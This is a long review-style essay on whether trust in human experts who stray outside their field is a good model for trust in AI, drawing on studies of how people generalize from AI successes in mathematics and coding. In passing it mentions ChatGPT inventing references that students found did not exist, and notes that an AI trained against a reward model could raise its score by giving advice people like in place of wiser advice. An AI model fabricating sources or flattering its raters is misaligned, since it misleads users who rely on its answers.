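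This kind of fallback can be reasonable for the individual and still help trespassers, because fame affects which experts people hear about. Most people could name a few famous scientists but no researcher who runs trials on colds. A specialist may be easy to find, but a listener who has already heard from a Nobel laureate may not realize they need to look for one. Brand and colleagues describe a similar difference during the pandemic, when many scientists began following epidemiologists on Twitter, while people outside science may have thought any biologist was a good enough source.

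The political experiments fit this account less well. Marks and colleagues' participants had seen direct evidence of who was good at sorting shapes, and they still leaned towards people who shared their politics. Perhaps that evidence was too hard to use, because they had to remember how four advisers had done over dozens of answers, whereas the quiz players could read each person's score on the screen. But that difficulty can't explain the result of Güngör's abortion study, in which the biographies stated each researcher's background plainly. Political agreement seems to sway people even when they can see good evidence of expertise.

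The account is also untested in the cases that matter most for trespassing. The quiz players chose between kinds of information, but never had to choose between a very popular player from another topic and a moderately popular one from the right topic. The four topics were clearly labelled and had little in common, and every player had just tried them all. Brand and colleagues expect people to be less selective when fields are unfamiliar or look alike, as physics and biology may to someone who knows little science. Güngör and colleagues similarly guess that Pauling's field, chemistry, might have seemed "close enough" to medicine.

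The prestige in the quiz was also only a count of how often strangers had copied one another in the previous few minutes, without the affection or familiarity that a public figure builds up over decades. Players could also ignore everyone and guess, with an even chance of being right. A patient deciding whether to try vitamin C for cancer has no such option, and may rely much more heavily on whichever expert they have heard of.

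## How people extrapolate from an AI's successes

Mathematics and coding are the fields in which AI has most clearly earned credibility. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) lists among AI's achievements a gold-medal performance at the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest and formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. It also cites a reported formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which bears on how prime numbers are distributed, in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs. Progress has been quick. As recently as June 2026, *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reported that the best model had solved only six or seven of ten research-level problems.

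People can easily verify answers to these tasks, so the credibility is well earned, at least within those fields. Most experiments on what people infer from an AI's successes used much weaker models. Those models' scores are out of date, but the experiments still show how people reason about AI.

### The ability model

A teacher who sees a pupil solve a hard equation will expect the pupil to manage simple sums. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, suggest that people judge AI in the same way. They describe this reasoning with an "ability model", in which each solver has a single ability, θ, and each problem has a difficulty, δ. The chance of success, *p*(θ, δ), rises with ability and falls with difficulty. The model also assumes that hard problems separate strong solvers from weak ones, so success on a hard problem is better evidence of high ability than success on an easy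 one. Likewise, failure on an easy problem is better evidence of low ability than failure on a hard one.

Suppose a strong solver gets 95% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones right, while a weak solver gets 80% and 15%. The table shows how an observer who initially thinks a new solver is equally likely to be strong or weak should revise that opinion. The numbers are made up, but any that fit the model would give the same ordering.

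| What the observer sees | Chance that the solver is strong | Expected success on another hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 38% |
| Success on a hard problem | 80% | 51% |
| Success on an easy problem | 54% | 39% |
| Failure on a hard problem | 32% | 29% |
| Failure on an easy problem | 20% | 24% |

In this model, an observer who trusts a solver with hard problems must trust the same solver at least as much with easy ones. This usually works for people, and examiners use similar models to grade school tests. But most people know far more about what other people find hard than about what an AI finds hard. Dreyfuss and Raux therefore propose that people use human difficulty as a stand-in, at least in part:

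perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 – λ) × actual difficulty for the AI

Dreyfuss and Raux use a number λ, between 0 and 1, for the degree of "human projection", the expectation that whatever predicts human performance also predicts an AI's. Projection does no harm if the same things are hard for humans and the AI. It can also be reasonable when they differ, because someone with only a vague idea of what is hard for an AI has little else to go on, which is why Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call it a bias.

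### Predicting ChatGPT's answers

To test the idea, Dreyfuss and Raux needed an AI whose mistakes didn't follow the human pattern. They took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international mathematics test for schoolchildren and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, answered 82% correctly in August 2023, compared with 67% for the adults. It missed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, so knowing how hard people found a problem didn't help predict whether ChatGPT would solve it.

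In the prediction experiment, 222 people judged how likely a randomly chosen person was to have solved each of ten problems, and 911 others did the same for ChatGPT. All participants tried the problems themselves first and could earn small bonuses for accurate predictions. The researchers didn't mention human test-takers to those judging ChatGPT.

People expected ChatGPT to solve more problems than a human overall (80% against 64%), but they also expected it to do worse on the problems that people find hard. Their predictions fell from about 90% on the easiest problems to about 65% on the hardest, while ChatGPT's real success rate was roughly flat, so they overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones.

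Predictions for humans fell about twice as steeply as those for ChatGPT, from 85% to 30%. People may have partly realized that an AI is different, or they may simply have treated ChatGPT as a person who was very good at mathematics. The second explanation is plausible because the most optimistic tenth of those judging a human gave predictions with nearly the same slope as those for ChatGPT.

Participants then predicted how the person or ChatGPT would do on one hard problem, saw how they had done on a different problem, and could revise their prediction. Their revisions were consistent with the ability model. The researchers' estimates imply that seeing ChatGPT solve one of the hardest problems raised predictions by about 13 percentage points more than seeing it solve one of the easiest, while seeing it fail on an easy problem lowered them by only about 5 points more than seeing it fail on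 a hard one.

The experiment used school problems, so it doesn't quite show that an AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis would enormously raise people's expectations of it. Dreyfuss and Raux note that their assumption about evidence would have to change for problems so hard that even very able solvers nearly always fail.

### Deciding which tasks to hand over

Dreyfuss and Raux cite a study in which highly trained consultants with access to GPT-4 became less productive when they misjudged whether it could do a task well. To see where such mistakes lead over time, Dreyfuss and Raux imagine a firm with two kinds of task, one easy for humans and one hard. The firm can give each kind to its staff or to an AI. It knows how good its staff are, but it can learn how good the AI is only by giving it tasks.

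They then look for choices the firm could settle on, using a concept called Berk–Nash equilibrium. A choice is an equilibrium if it looks best given what the firm believes about the AI, and if that belief, which may be false, fits the results of the choice better than any other belief the firm's model of the world allows.

Suppose the firm projects fully (λ = 1). Dreyfuss and Raux prove that giving the AI only one kind of task is then never an equilibrium, even when it would be the most profitable choice. Take an AI that beats the staff at the hard task but not at the easy one:

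1. The firm tries the AI on the hard task, sees it do better than the staff and concludes that it has more ability.
2. In the ability model, a more able solver is better at everything, so the firm gives the AI the easy task too.
3. The results are now mixed, but the firm can only explain them with a single level of ability. If the AI does well enough on the hard task, the firm still rates it above the staff and keeps it on both tasks. Otherwise the firm stops using it.

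Not using the AI is always an equilibrium, because a firm that never tries it sees nothing that would change its mind. If the technology improves gradually, such a firm adopts it too late and then uses it for too many tasks.

Dreyfuss and Raux tested a weaker version of this prediction, since real people may project only partly. Participants chose 60 times whether to give a mathematics problem to a human or an AI, and after each choice they saw whether their pick had solved it. Half the problems were easy for humans, who solved 78% of them, and half were hard for humans, who solved 23%. The AI solved 66% of each kind. At the end, participants chose who would answer ten more problems of each kind. The best choice was a human for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones.

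Fifty-nine participants saw an AI called Morgan, which had a human-like logo and appeared to type out its answers. The other 58 saw a "black box" described without any human references. The researchers expected the black box to make people project less.

| Final choice | Morgan | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| AI for both kinds of problem | 34% | 15% |
| AI for hard problems only (the best choice) | 55% | 73% |

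So presenting the AI as a black box more than halved full adoption. These groups were small, but the researchers had found the same drop in an earlier sample of 309 people. In that sample, the black box didn't lead more people to the best choice, apparently because many participants misjudged which problems humans found hard. The later participants knew that one kind of problem was at "grade school" level and the other at "high school" level. The evidence that a human-like presentation encourages full adoption is therefore stronger than the evidence that removing it improves decisions.

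Even with Morgan, most people settled on partial adoption, which the theorem rules out for someone who projects fully. They evidently learned that the AI was better at one kind of problem and worse at the other. Some of those who adopted it fully may also have been unlucky. A participant who split the 30 easy problems evenly between human and AI would have about a three in ten chance of seeing the AI do at least as well as the humans. Their mistake also had little effect, since using the AI for everything would lose only about one correct answer in twenty. Luck doesn't explain the difference between the groups, but it does mean that projection can't account for all of the 34%.

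### Odd mistakes

People who expect an AI to succeed and fail like a human should be especially put off by mistakes that no human would make. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with Dewey, a chatbot on the economist Emily Oster's parenting website, ParentData. Dewey matches each question to a stock of human-checked answers, so its answers are sound, but it sometimes answers the wrong question.

One parent asked which brand of car seat to buy. Advice on whether to put the seat in the front or the back wouldn't help, but a person might misread the question that way. Advice on the best brand of baby food would be equally useless and much stranger. The researchers found five pairs of real conversations like this. In each pair, other parents had rated the two answers as equally unhelpful but had judged one to be a much more likely mistake for a reasonable human to make.

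In the main experiment, 905 people who had young children or were expecting a child read three conversations in which Dewey gave a good answer, then two in which it failed. About half saw the more reasonable mistakes and half saw the odd ones. Trust fell in both groups, but it fell 75% further among those who saw the odd mistakes, and their estimates of Dewey's accuracy fell 80% further. Given a choice between a link to the chatbot and a link to a collection of parenting articles, 39% of the people who had seen odd mistakes chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others.

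Afterwards, 1.3% of those who saw odd mistakes (about 6 people) used Dewey, compared with 3.3% of those who saw reasonable ones (about 15 people). These figures measure actual behaviour, but so few people used Dewey that the difference in use is much less certain than the difference in trust.

Dreyfuss and Raux argue that people read too much into Dewey's odd mistakes, because most of its answers are useful and the odd ones don't show that it is a poor system. A parent who doesn't know how Dewey works can hardly be expected to know this. Some parents may also have missed the reasonable mistakes, since advice about car seats can look like an answer to a question about car seats even when it doesn't answer it. If so, odd mistakes may reduce trust in an AI more than reasonable ones do partly because they are easier to notice, which also makes them less likely to mislead anyone.

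### How current models fail at easy tasks

Human projection misleads people today to the extent that the tasks that are hard for AI differ from those that are hard for humans. Researchers have long observed that machines can fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at ones people find hard, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. Kelly and colleagues measured how much of this pattern remains, using 544 questions that most people can answer. One question asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

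On a single try, the five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% of these questions right. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the researchers also measured how often a model was consistently right across repeated tries and variants. On this stricter measure, the same five models averaged 85.8%. Part of the drop is expected even if errors are random, because a model that is right 97% of the time would then get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time.

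Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate test with 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people, also found consistent weaknesses.

Kelly and colleagues began with widely shared social media posts about elementary AI errors, then wrote new questions and kept only those that at least one leading model had got wrong. A failure also had to look absurd given the model's reputation. Because these questions were deliberately awkward, the best models probably do better than 96% to 98% on ordinary easy questions, so human projection is a much better guide to them than it was to ChatGPT in 2023. Someone who has seen one of these models prove a theorem can reasonably expect it to answer a simple question correctly, but it would be riskier to expect a thousand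 correct answers in a row, especially to questions about pictures.

The researchers' choice of questions also resembles what the public hears about AI. People share AI mistakes that seem absurd, and journalists report AI proofs of famous conjectures. In the ability model, failures on easy tasks and successes on hard ones should change opinion most, so people who hear mainly about these may swing between trusting AI too little and too much.

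### From one subject to another

We can't learn much from the experiments on school problems about what people expect when an AI changes subject entirely, such as from proving a theorem to advising someone on a divorce. For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 judgments about how success in one subject affects expectations in others. The questions came from 79 sets of test material in subjects such as mathematics, literature, law and business. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer one question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate.

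When the researchers paired questions at random, most pairs did not change anyone's expectations. They therefore trained a program to pick out pairs that were likely to do so and asked about those more often. This gave them more changes to study, but it also made the full set of judgments overstate how often people generalize.

Dreyfuss and Raux summarize the findings as showing that people generalize from mathematics to physics but not from mathematics to literature. Vafa and colleagues give a similar example, in which people who see a model answer college physics questions expect it to manage elementary mathematics but conclude nothing about its knowledge of Japanese literature. This example is an illustration, not a measured result. Dreyfuss and Raux think people generalize this way because they see mathematical ability as more closely related to ability in physics than in literature.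 If so, people assume that abilities are related in AI in the way a sensible listener would assume they are in a human expert, much as players in the prestige quiz preferred information about the right topic.

People who generalize only to closely related subjects can still go wrong. Vafa and colleagues point out that a model's performance in practice depends on which questions people decide to ask it:

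performance in use = Σ *h*(*x* | *f*) × *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*))

Here *h* is the share of the questions put to model *f* that are question *x*, and *t* is 1 if the model answers *x* correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. The second model is better because it can do more. But a user who sees that the first model can do only arithmetic will ask it nothing else, and its answers will always be right. If the same user concludes that the second model is good at mathematics in general and asks it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of its answers will be wrong.

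Vafa and colleagues found some evidence that a short interaction with an AI model can make people overconfident in it. When mistakes mattered a lot, this overconfidence meant that more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them. The larger models matched people's expectations better when mistakes mattered less.

### Carrying expectations between tasks

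In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 Americans used the same simulated AI assistant for three kinds of task: checking grammar, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. Vafa's participants judged a model from a single answer and never worked with it. Much of the earlier research on trust in automation, in settings such as aviation and driving, let people use a system, but usually for one kind of task.

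The researchers scripted the AI's answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures, and varied the order of the tasks. Each task had ten rounds, for 7,200 rounds in all. In each round, participants decided whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

Participants' opinions of the AI's accuracy on one task partly carried over to the next. Someone who rated the AI 10 percentage points more accurate than another participant did at the end of one task began the next task expecting it to be about 3 to 4 points more accurate. Participants who thought the AI was more accurate were also more likely to let it answer for them.

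Some of this link may come from people who rate everything generously. Biswas and colleagues allowed for differences between participants, but each person changed tasks only twice, so it is hard to separate generous rating completely from carry-over between tasks. However, the AI's actual accuracy on one task also predicted people's expectations for the next, as long as the analysis left out the opinions they had formed in between. This suggests at least some of the carry-over came from their experience with the AI.

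Biswas and colleagues regard any carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated, but that standard seems too strict. If an AI that is good at one task tends to be at least slightly better at others, success in one is some evidence of success in the next. The participants could not have known that the researchers had fixed the AI's accuracy in advance. By the simple model used earlier for human experts, carrying over 3 points in 10 would be about right if ability in the two tasks correlated at 0.3. The model does not show whether real AI skills correlate this strongly.

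More worryingly, people were slow to correct their expectations. On average, they revised them only about half as much as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, would require. This happened even though they saw the right answer after every round, which people asking an AI for advice rarely do.

People can also extend their expectations of one system to others. Biswas and colleagues cite an experiment in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use other, unrelated algorithms. In another experiment, people who had watched one AI behave harmfully became more distrustful of AI systems in general, and their distrust spread further than distrust of humans did in the same situation. Pauling's mistakes about vitamin C presumably didn't make many people doubt chemists in general, but people may be more willing to treat one AI's conduct as evidence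 about the rest.

### Trust by task

Surveys of people who already use AI show that they trust it more for some tasks than for others. In *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, Bouyzourn and Birch (2025) asked 115 students at the University of Edinburgh to rate how much they trusted ChatGPT for each of eleven tasks, on a scale from 1 to 5. They also asked about overall trust. The table shows five of the tasks.

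| Task | Average trust | Correlation with overall trust |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 3.01 | 0.09 |
| Gathering information | 2.86 | 0.23 |
| Writing | 2.79 | 0.16 |
| Problem-solving | 2.52 | 0.24 |
| Finding references | 2.19 | 0.31 |

Coding was among the tasks for which the 115 students trusted ChatGPT most, but those who trusted its code more didn't clearly trust it more overall. If success in coding raised people's trust in an AI generally, we would expect a stronger link. A modest link is still possible, because with a sample this size the true correlation could plausibly be as high as about 0.27. Two thirds of the students were studying computer science, so they may have been unusually aware that writing code is a specialized skill.

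Students' trust in ChatGPT's references had the strongest link with their overall trust in it, although they trusted it less for references than for any other task. Bouyzourn and Birch suspect that some students mistook confident answers for accurate ones. Alternatively, students who had caught ChatGPT inventing references may have come to trust it less overall, while those who had never checked did not. One postgraduate said he had trusted ChatGPT to gather information until he looked up its references and found that they didn't exist.

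Another student trusted ChatGPT to fix errors in code because "either it gets it right or I still have the bug". He was relying more on being able to check the fix than on ChatGPT's skill. That kind of trust gives him no reason to believe the AI about anything he can't check.

*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) found that students also varied their trust by task when the AI could act for them. Twenty computer science undergraduates used OpenClaw, an AI agent that can handle files and send messages, for five everyday tasks. They gave it wide freedom to find a document or plan a schedule. Their trust fell to 3.10 out of 5 when it had to write and send an email to a professor, and nearly all of them wanted it to ask before acting. They didn't react the same way when it checked whether coursework was ready to submit, even though the stakes were higher.

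Pochampally and colleagues conclude that people set their trust for each task and not for the agent as a whole. This is compatible with the finding that expectations carry over, because people can do both. Biswas's participants expected more of the AI on travel and pictures than on grammar, but they still started from their general impression of it. The OpenClaw students were also reacting to more than the AI's competence, since they objected when it acted without showing them first, even if they thought it had done the job well.

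### From proofs to personal advice

None of these studies showed people an AI's success in mathematics or coding and then measured how much they trusted its moral, personal or political advice. Vafa's results suggest that the effect on trust would be small, since people rarely generalize between subjects that seem unrelated. Biswas's results suggest that it could be larger for people who use the same assistant for everything, because they form a general impression of it. The two studies differ in too many ways to say which better predicts the effect. Vafa's participants saw one answer from an unnamed model, while Biswas's spent ten rounds on each task with a single assistant.

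Researchers could test directly whether an AI's success in mathematics gives it authority on moral questions. Every participant would get the same advice from the same AI, for example on whether to report a colleague's misconduct. Beforehand, some would see the AI solve a famous mathematical problem, others would see it give good advice on similar dilemmas, and the rest would see no record. If the people who saw the proof trusted the advice more than those who saw no record, authority would have transferred from mathematics. Comparing them with the people who saw the earlier advice would show whether they gave the proof too much weight relative to more relevant evidence.

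The comparison with no record would be especially informative because it resembles how people often get such advice. Biswas's participants could find out within ten rounds that an assistant that did well with pictures was poor at grammar, but someone who asks an AI whether to report a colleague may never find out whether the answer was good, and so may keep relying on the impression the AI made elsewhere.

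## Whether deference to human experts is a good model for trust in AI

The evidence seems to best fit the view that deference to human experts is a fairly good model of the people who listen to AI but a bad model of the AI itself. This view is a synthesis of research on both. Someone who asks an AI whether to report a colleague is in much the same position as someone who picked up Pauling's paperback in 1970. They can't easily check the advice, they know its source has done remarkable things in another field, and they have to decide how much that should count. This similarity suggests that the model is a good one and that the lessons about trespassing also apply to AI. The opposite view is that the model misleads, because an AI differs from a chemist in too many of the ways that matter.

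### How far listeners behave the same way

Deference to human experts works best as a model of how listeners decide what to trust. Players in the prestige quiz relied on credibility from other topics when they had nothing better to go on, and people predicting ChatGPT's performance in mathematics relied on what humans find hard. Dreyfuss and Raux give two reasons for this human projection. Predicting an AI's performance is complicated, so people with little experience of AI use the predictions they would make about a person. Companies also often design AI systems to resemble people, so the model fits listeners partly because companies have encouraged the projection.

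It is less clear that listeners have nothing else to go on when they can't check the advice. A reader of Pauling's book couldn't question him. Someone using an AI can ask what evidence supports an answer, ask for the opposite case, or put the same question again in a new conversation with the details rearranged. If the AI recommends reporting the colleague in one conversation and keeping quiet in the next, the user has learned something about its reliability without knowing the right answer. A human expert would probably remember the first conversation and try to be consistent. (The test only works in one direction, since an AI can give the same bad advice every time.)

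Getting a second opinion is harder with AI than with human experts. Watson tells novices to consult several experts from nearby fields, which helps because those experts have different training and tend to make different mistakes. Asking the same AI twice isn't like consulting two experts, and AIs from different companies have learned from much of the same text. Levy points out that agreement counts for less when experts copy one another, and this problem is therefore even worse for someone who consults only AIs.

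### Whether an AI can be an authority

Philosophers disagree about whether people can defer to an AI at all. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, separates expertise from authority. An expert must know much more about a field than most people do. An epistemic authority only has to be much better placed to know about it than a particular listener, so a medical student can be an authority for her grandfather without being an expert. Lange uses the philosopher Christoph Jäger's definition, which limits authority to a particular field and time and requires the listener to believe correctly that the authority is able and prepared to help.

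Some accounts also require an authority to have beliefs and be able to give reasons for them, which might rule out AI. The philosopher Rico Hauswald requires only that an authority be better placed to provide reliable knowledge, and Lange agrees with him that some AI systems may qualify. Lange also argues that any account requiring beliefs must be wrong, because AI systems plainly serve as authorities already. This conclusion is premature, since few people would call an oven thermometer an authority, even though it is more reliable about the temperature than any cook.

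Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue that an AI cannot be an expert because expertise requires intellectual abilities and a kind of understanding that AI systems lack. But they think that a person who uses an AI well can form a hybrid with it, and that this hybrid can be both an expert and an authority. IBME's *New Publication*, a summary from an ethics institute at the University of Zurich, adds that an AI alone can have only weak authority in certain contexts.

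The hybrid describes a radiologist who uses a program to read scans and knows when to overrule it well enough, but it is less helpful for someone who asks a chatbot about their marriage, because the human in that hybrid is a novice. The claim about intellectual abilities is also harder to defend than it was in 2024, now that AI proves famous conjectures. A critic can still deny that this is real understanding, but a listener mostly wants to know whether the next answer is likely to be right.

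Mizrahi (2025), replying to Hauswald in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, objects that language models can't be epistemic authorities if they can't take responsibility or be held accountable. But whether a claim deserves belief doesn't depend on whether anyone will answer for it. Pauling's work on chemical bonds, for example, deserves as much belief now as it did when he was alive to defend it.

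Part of the disagreement is about words. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a thesis on AI and social epistemology, points out that philosophers built most of the relevant concepts around humans. For example, they usually define testimony as requiring an intention to communicate, which current AIs probably lack. Löschke (2025), in *Credible LLMs*, starts instead from the role a language model plays. He argues that if it acts as an adviser, people should treat it as a participant in their practices of exchanging knowledge, and its designers should make it a credible provider of reasons as well as a reliable source. Either vocabulary works for deciding how much to believe an AI, as long as it keeps Jäger's restriction to a particular field.

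### What a track record justifies

Even if an AI is an authority, its answers might either replace a user's own reasons or only add to them. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski has argued for replacement for human authorities, and the usual support for this is the authority's track record. If an AI gets 95% of a set of yes-or-no questions right, a user gets 70% right, and their errors are independent, they will disagree on 32% of the questions, and the AI will be right in 89% of those disagreements. The user will be right 95% of the time if she always follows the AI, but only 82.5% of the time if she sticks to her own answer in a random half of the disagreements.

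These numbers are made up, but the argument applies to any authority that is much more reliable than the listener, provided its record comes from the same kind of question. If the AI is right only 70% of the time about disputes at work, it will be wrong in half of its disagreements with the user, and she will gain nothing by following it. She can't tell from its record in mathematics which of these situations she is in.

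Lange rejects replacement for AI. Users may assume that such a successful system has already taken their own reasons into account when it hasn't. So Lange recommends giving a recognized AI authority a lot of weight by default, but withholding or reconsidering that deference in any of four situations:

- The question is outside the field in which people have validated the AI.
- There is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making errors.
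- A human or AI authority of similar reliability disagrees.
- The user has reasons that the AI plausibly didn't consider.

The first of these is trespassing from the listener's side. Lange thinks few current systems meet the conditions for default deference, though programs that read medical images can come close after rigorous clinical testing. On this account, it would be a mistake to accept an AI's personal advice because it is good at mathematical proofs, even if the advice turned out to be good.

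Lange also argues that AI lacks the signs, such as hesitation and self-doubt, that reveal a human expert's uncertainty. This is an overstatement for language models, which often write out their reasoning, including doubts and corrections. But these signs may not mean what they would in a person. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether features such as hedging, self-correction, expressions of confidence, text length and tool use could predict how capable 16 AI models were. The predictions were not reliably better than assuming that every model was average.

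An AI judge that compared two models' answers side by side did much better, though not always for good reasons. In one physics example, both answers were correct, and the judge picked the more capable model because its answer had a fuller derivation. The judge missed a false statement in that derivation. Human novices could easily choose an answer for the same reason, especially if they can't follow the derivation.

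### One name for every subject

A human expert usually has a stated field, which Bromme and Thomm's students and the French newspaper readers could match to the topic. The cover of Pauling's book didn't name his field, but readers could look up what he had won his prize for. A general-purpose AI answers questions about number theory, chest pain and divorce under one name and often in the same tone, so the listener has no field to compare with the question.

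Lange's condition about validated fields works well for specialized systems. A hospital can find out what kinds of scan a program's developers tested it on. The boundary is much harder to draw for a general-purpose assistant. Depending on how strict they are, users might place almost every question outside it, or none. Some people draw their own boundaries, like the Edinburgh students who trusted ChatGPT more for coding than for references. But those students could run the code and look up the references, and there is no similar way to check an answer about whether someone should have forgiven their brother.

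It also isn't obvious which labels would be right for an AI. Human fields reflect how people learn. Someone who can read an X-ray has usually been to medical school, so she can probably interpret a blood test too. An AI's strengths may divide along other lines, such as between text and pictures, or between checkable tasks and the rest. "Good at medicine" would be misleading for an AI that excels in written exams but misreads a photograph of a rash. Ballantyne's definition still applies, because it treats a field as a set of questions, and the questions a computer can mark are one such set. But people can no longer infer from the name of a profession which questions belong to the set.

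Disclaimers have a similar problem. Gerken asks experts to give a warning, which is informative because they give it only sometimes. A company that printed the warning under every answer would follow the guideline but wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to doubt.

### Evidence without proven skill

Ballantyne's two conditions for expertise are evidence and skill, and an AI comes much closer than most outsiders to meeting the evidence condition. A language model has trained on a large share of what doctors, lawyers and moral philosophers have written, probably more than any specialist could read. So a common reason for suspecting outsiders, that they haven't done the reading, hardly applies to an AI.

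The remaining question is skill. Wineburg's medievalist knew how to weigh historical documents but had never studied the ones in front of him. An AI, however, may have the documents without a proven ability to weigh them. For human trespassers, a lack of skill seemed a more serious problem than unfamiliarity with the evidence.

But an AI may have the skill. Specialists publish a lot about how they weigh evidence. For example, they explain in reviews why they discount small trials, and they criticize bad trials in letters to journals. An AI that learned from this might acquire some of what Levy and Varley call the guardrails, which they think human outsiders almost always lack. Or it might just repeat what a field's members say most often, including their mistakes. The only way to find out is to test the AI in that field, however good its proofs are.

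Some evidence also never reaches the literature. Watson's hematologist knew that her patient wasn't getting enough nutrition. An AI trained on every paper about bone marrow transplants would still need someone to tell it about that patient's nutrition.

### What success in mathematics predicts

The earlier calculation for human experts assumed that ability in one field is correlated with ability in another. We can't assume the same about AI. Developers can train an AI on enormous numbers of math and coding problems because a computer can mark the answers. This might greatly improve those skills but do little for its other skills.

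*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards improves an AI outside the subjects it was trained on. In this kind of training, a model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and the training reinforces whatever led to correct ones. The study compared 18 openly available models with their versions from before this training. Models trained on mathematics, coding or both gained an average of 11.1 percentage points on mathematics tests and 5.8 on coding tests, but lost 0.3 points on tests of law, finance, medicine and fact-checking.

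Because those models came from different developers, Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of one small model, each on 40,000 problems from a single area. The copy trained on mathematics improved at mathematics and coding but got worse at the other subjects.

These models were far weaker than today's, and some of the scores look odd. Before any of the extra training, one model scored 3.3% on a set of medical questions whose only possible answers were yes, no and maybe. Guessing would have got about a third right, so the model was probably failing to answer in the expected form. Also, although the results suggest that practice at mathematics didn't make the models better at law, a model could still be good at law for some other reason.

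A newer experiment, *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), found that gains on open-ended tasks levelled off when the reward came from a program that checks answers. Larger gains required a reward model, a second AI that scores answers using preferences it has learned. An AI could raise its score from a reward model by giving wiser advice or by giving advice that people like better, and the user may not be able to tell which it has done.

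Success in mathematics might be a sign of other skills even if training on mathematics does not improve them. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* tested predictions from one field to another. An AI judge compared models' correct answers to easy problems in one field, and the researchers used its verdicts to predict how the models would do on harder problems in a different field. Verdicts on coding predicted ability in mathematics and science about as well as verdicts from those fields did. But verdicts on mathematics predicted coding ability with a squared error of 2.52, no better than the 2.14 from assuming that every model was average, while verdicts on coding predicted it with an error of 0.14.

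Mathematical ability and coding ability appear to be related in AI. A correlation is the same in both directions, so coding could hardly have predicted mathematics so well if they were unrelated. Mathematics was probably the weaker predictor because a correct answer to an easy problem reveals little about the model, while a long coding task reveals more. An onlooker can therefore learn little about an AI's other abilities from watching it do mathematics, even if its abilities are related. A proof of a famous conjecture may reveal more than an easy problem, but this study can't show that. It also can't show anything about advice, because all four of its fields (mathematics, coding, science and cybersecurity) consist of questions with checkable answers.

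### Patel's forecast

One prominent argument that generalizes from mathematics to every other field doesn't depend on this correlation. The podcaster Patel (2026) describes a change of mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but in November predicted that AI would match the best human experts in every field by 2030.

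Patel argues that AI should soon match the best human AI researchers because it has improved so quickly at mathematics. In 2023, AI models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and by the autumn of 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI research resembles mathematics because it has clear measures of success, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. On this argument, automated research would then compress years of progress into one year, and the resulting systems would be better at everything.

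Patel (2026) argues in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that AI's success in mathematics will lead to success in other fields through research that hasn't happened yet. A listener who trusts a chatbot on divorce because it can prove theorems is making a different inference, about what the chatbot can do now. Patel says that current AIs are worse than humans at almost everything, and calls GPT-6 a "narrow intelligence" because it can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't take over Patel's video editing. Someone could therefore accept Patel's forecast without trusting today's AI any more as an adviser.

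The forecast is also disputed. Cindy Wu objected that most of the work is turning fuzzy ideas into measures that an AI can't game. Patel replied that good general measures already exist, such as how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen. Such measures may be enough to guide research, but none that Patel mentions would show whether a person got good advice about their marriage. According to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil, who expects slower progress, gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will make AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

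### Duties, reputation and exclusion

On DiPaolo's account, a trespassing expert neglects the novices who rely on her. An AI probably can't neglect anyone, so it makes more sense to ask what its developer owes to users. Pauling's publisher put the Nobel Prize on the cover of a book about colds. A company does something similar if it advertises an AI's proofs to people who will ask the same AI about their health. DiPaolo doesn't discuss this case, but his reasoning seems to extend to it, since the company can foresee that novices will rely on the AI's health advice. The company arguably has a heavier duty than the publisher, because it can change both how it presents the AI and how the AI answers.

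A human expert's reputation also gives her a reason to be careful, though it didn't restrain Pauling much. With AI, the reputation at stake is again the company's, and bad advice will damage it only if users find out it was bad. An AI's reputation can also outlast the system that earned it. Patel describes GPT-6 as far better than GPT-3 at nearly everything, yet their names differ by only one digit. If people revise their expectations as slowly as Biswas's participants did, many will judge a new system by an old one's record.

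Satta's remedies for trespassing witnesses depend on a judge who can exclude the witness and a lawyer who can cross-examine, and a conversation with a chatbot has neither. The nearest equivalent to exclusion would be for the company to make the AI decline questions outside the fields where someone has tested it. This would do more harm than excluding a witness does, because lawyers can look for an expert in the right field, while someone with a question at midnight may have nobody else to ask.

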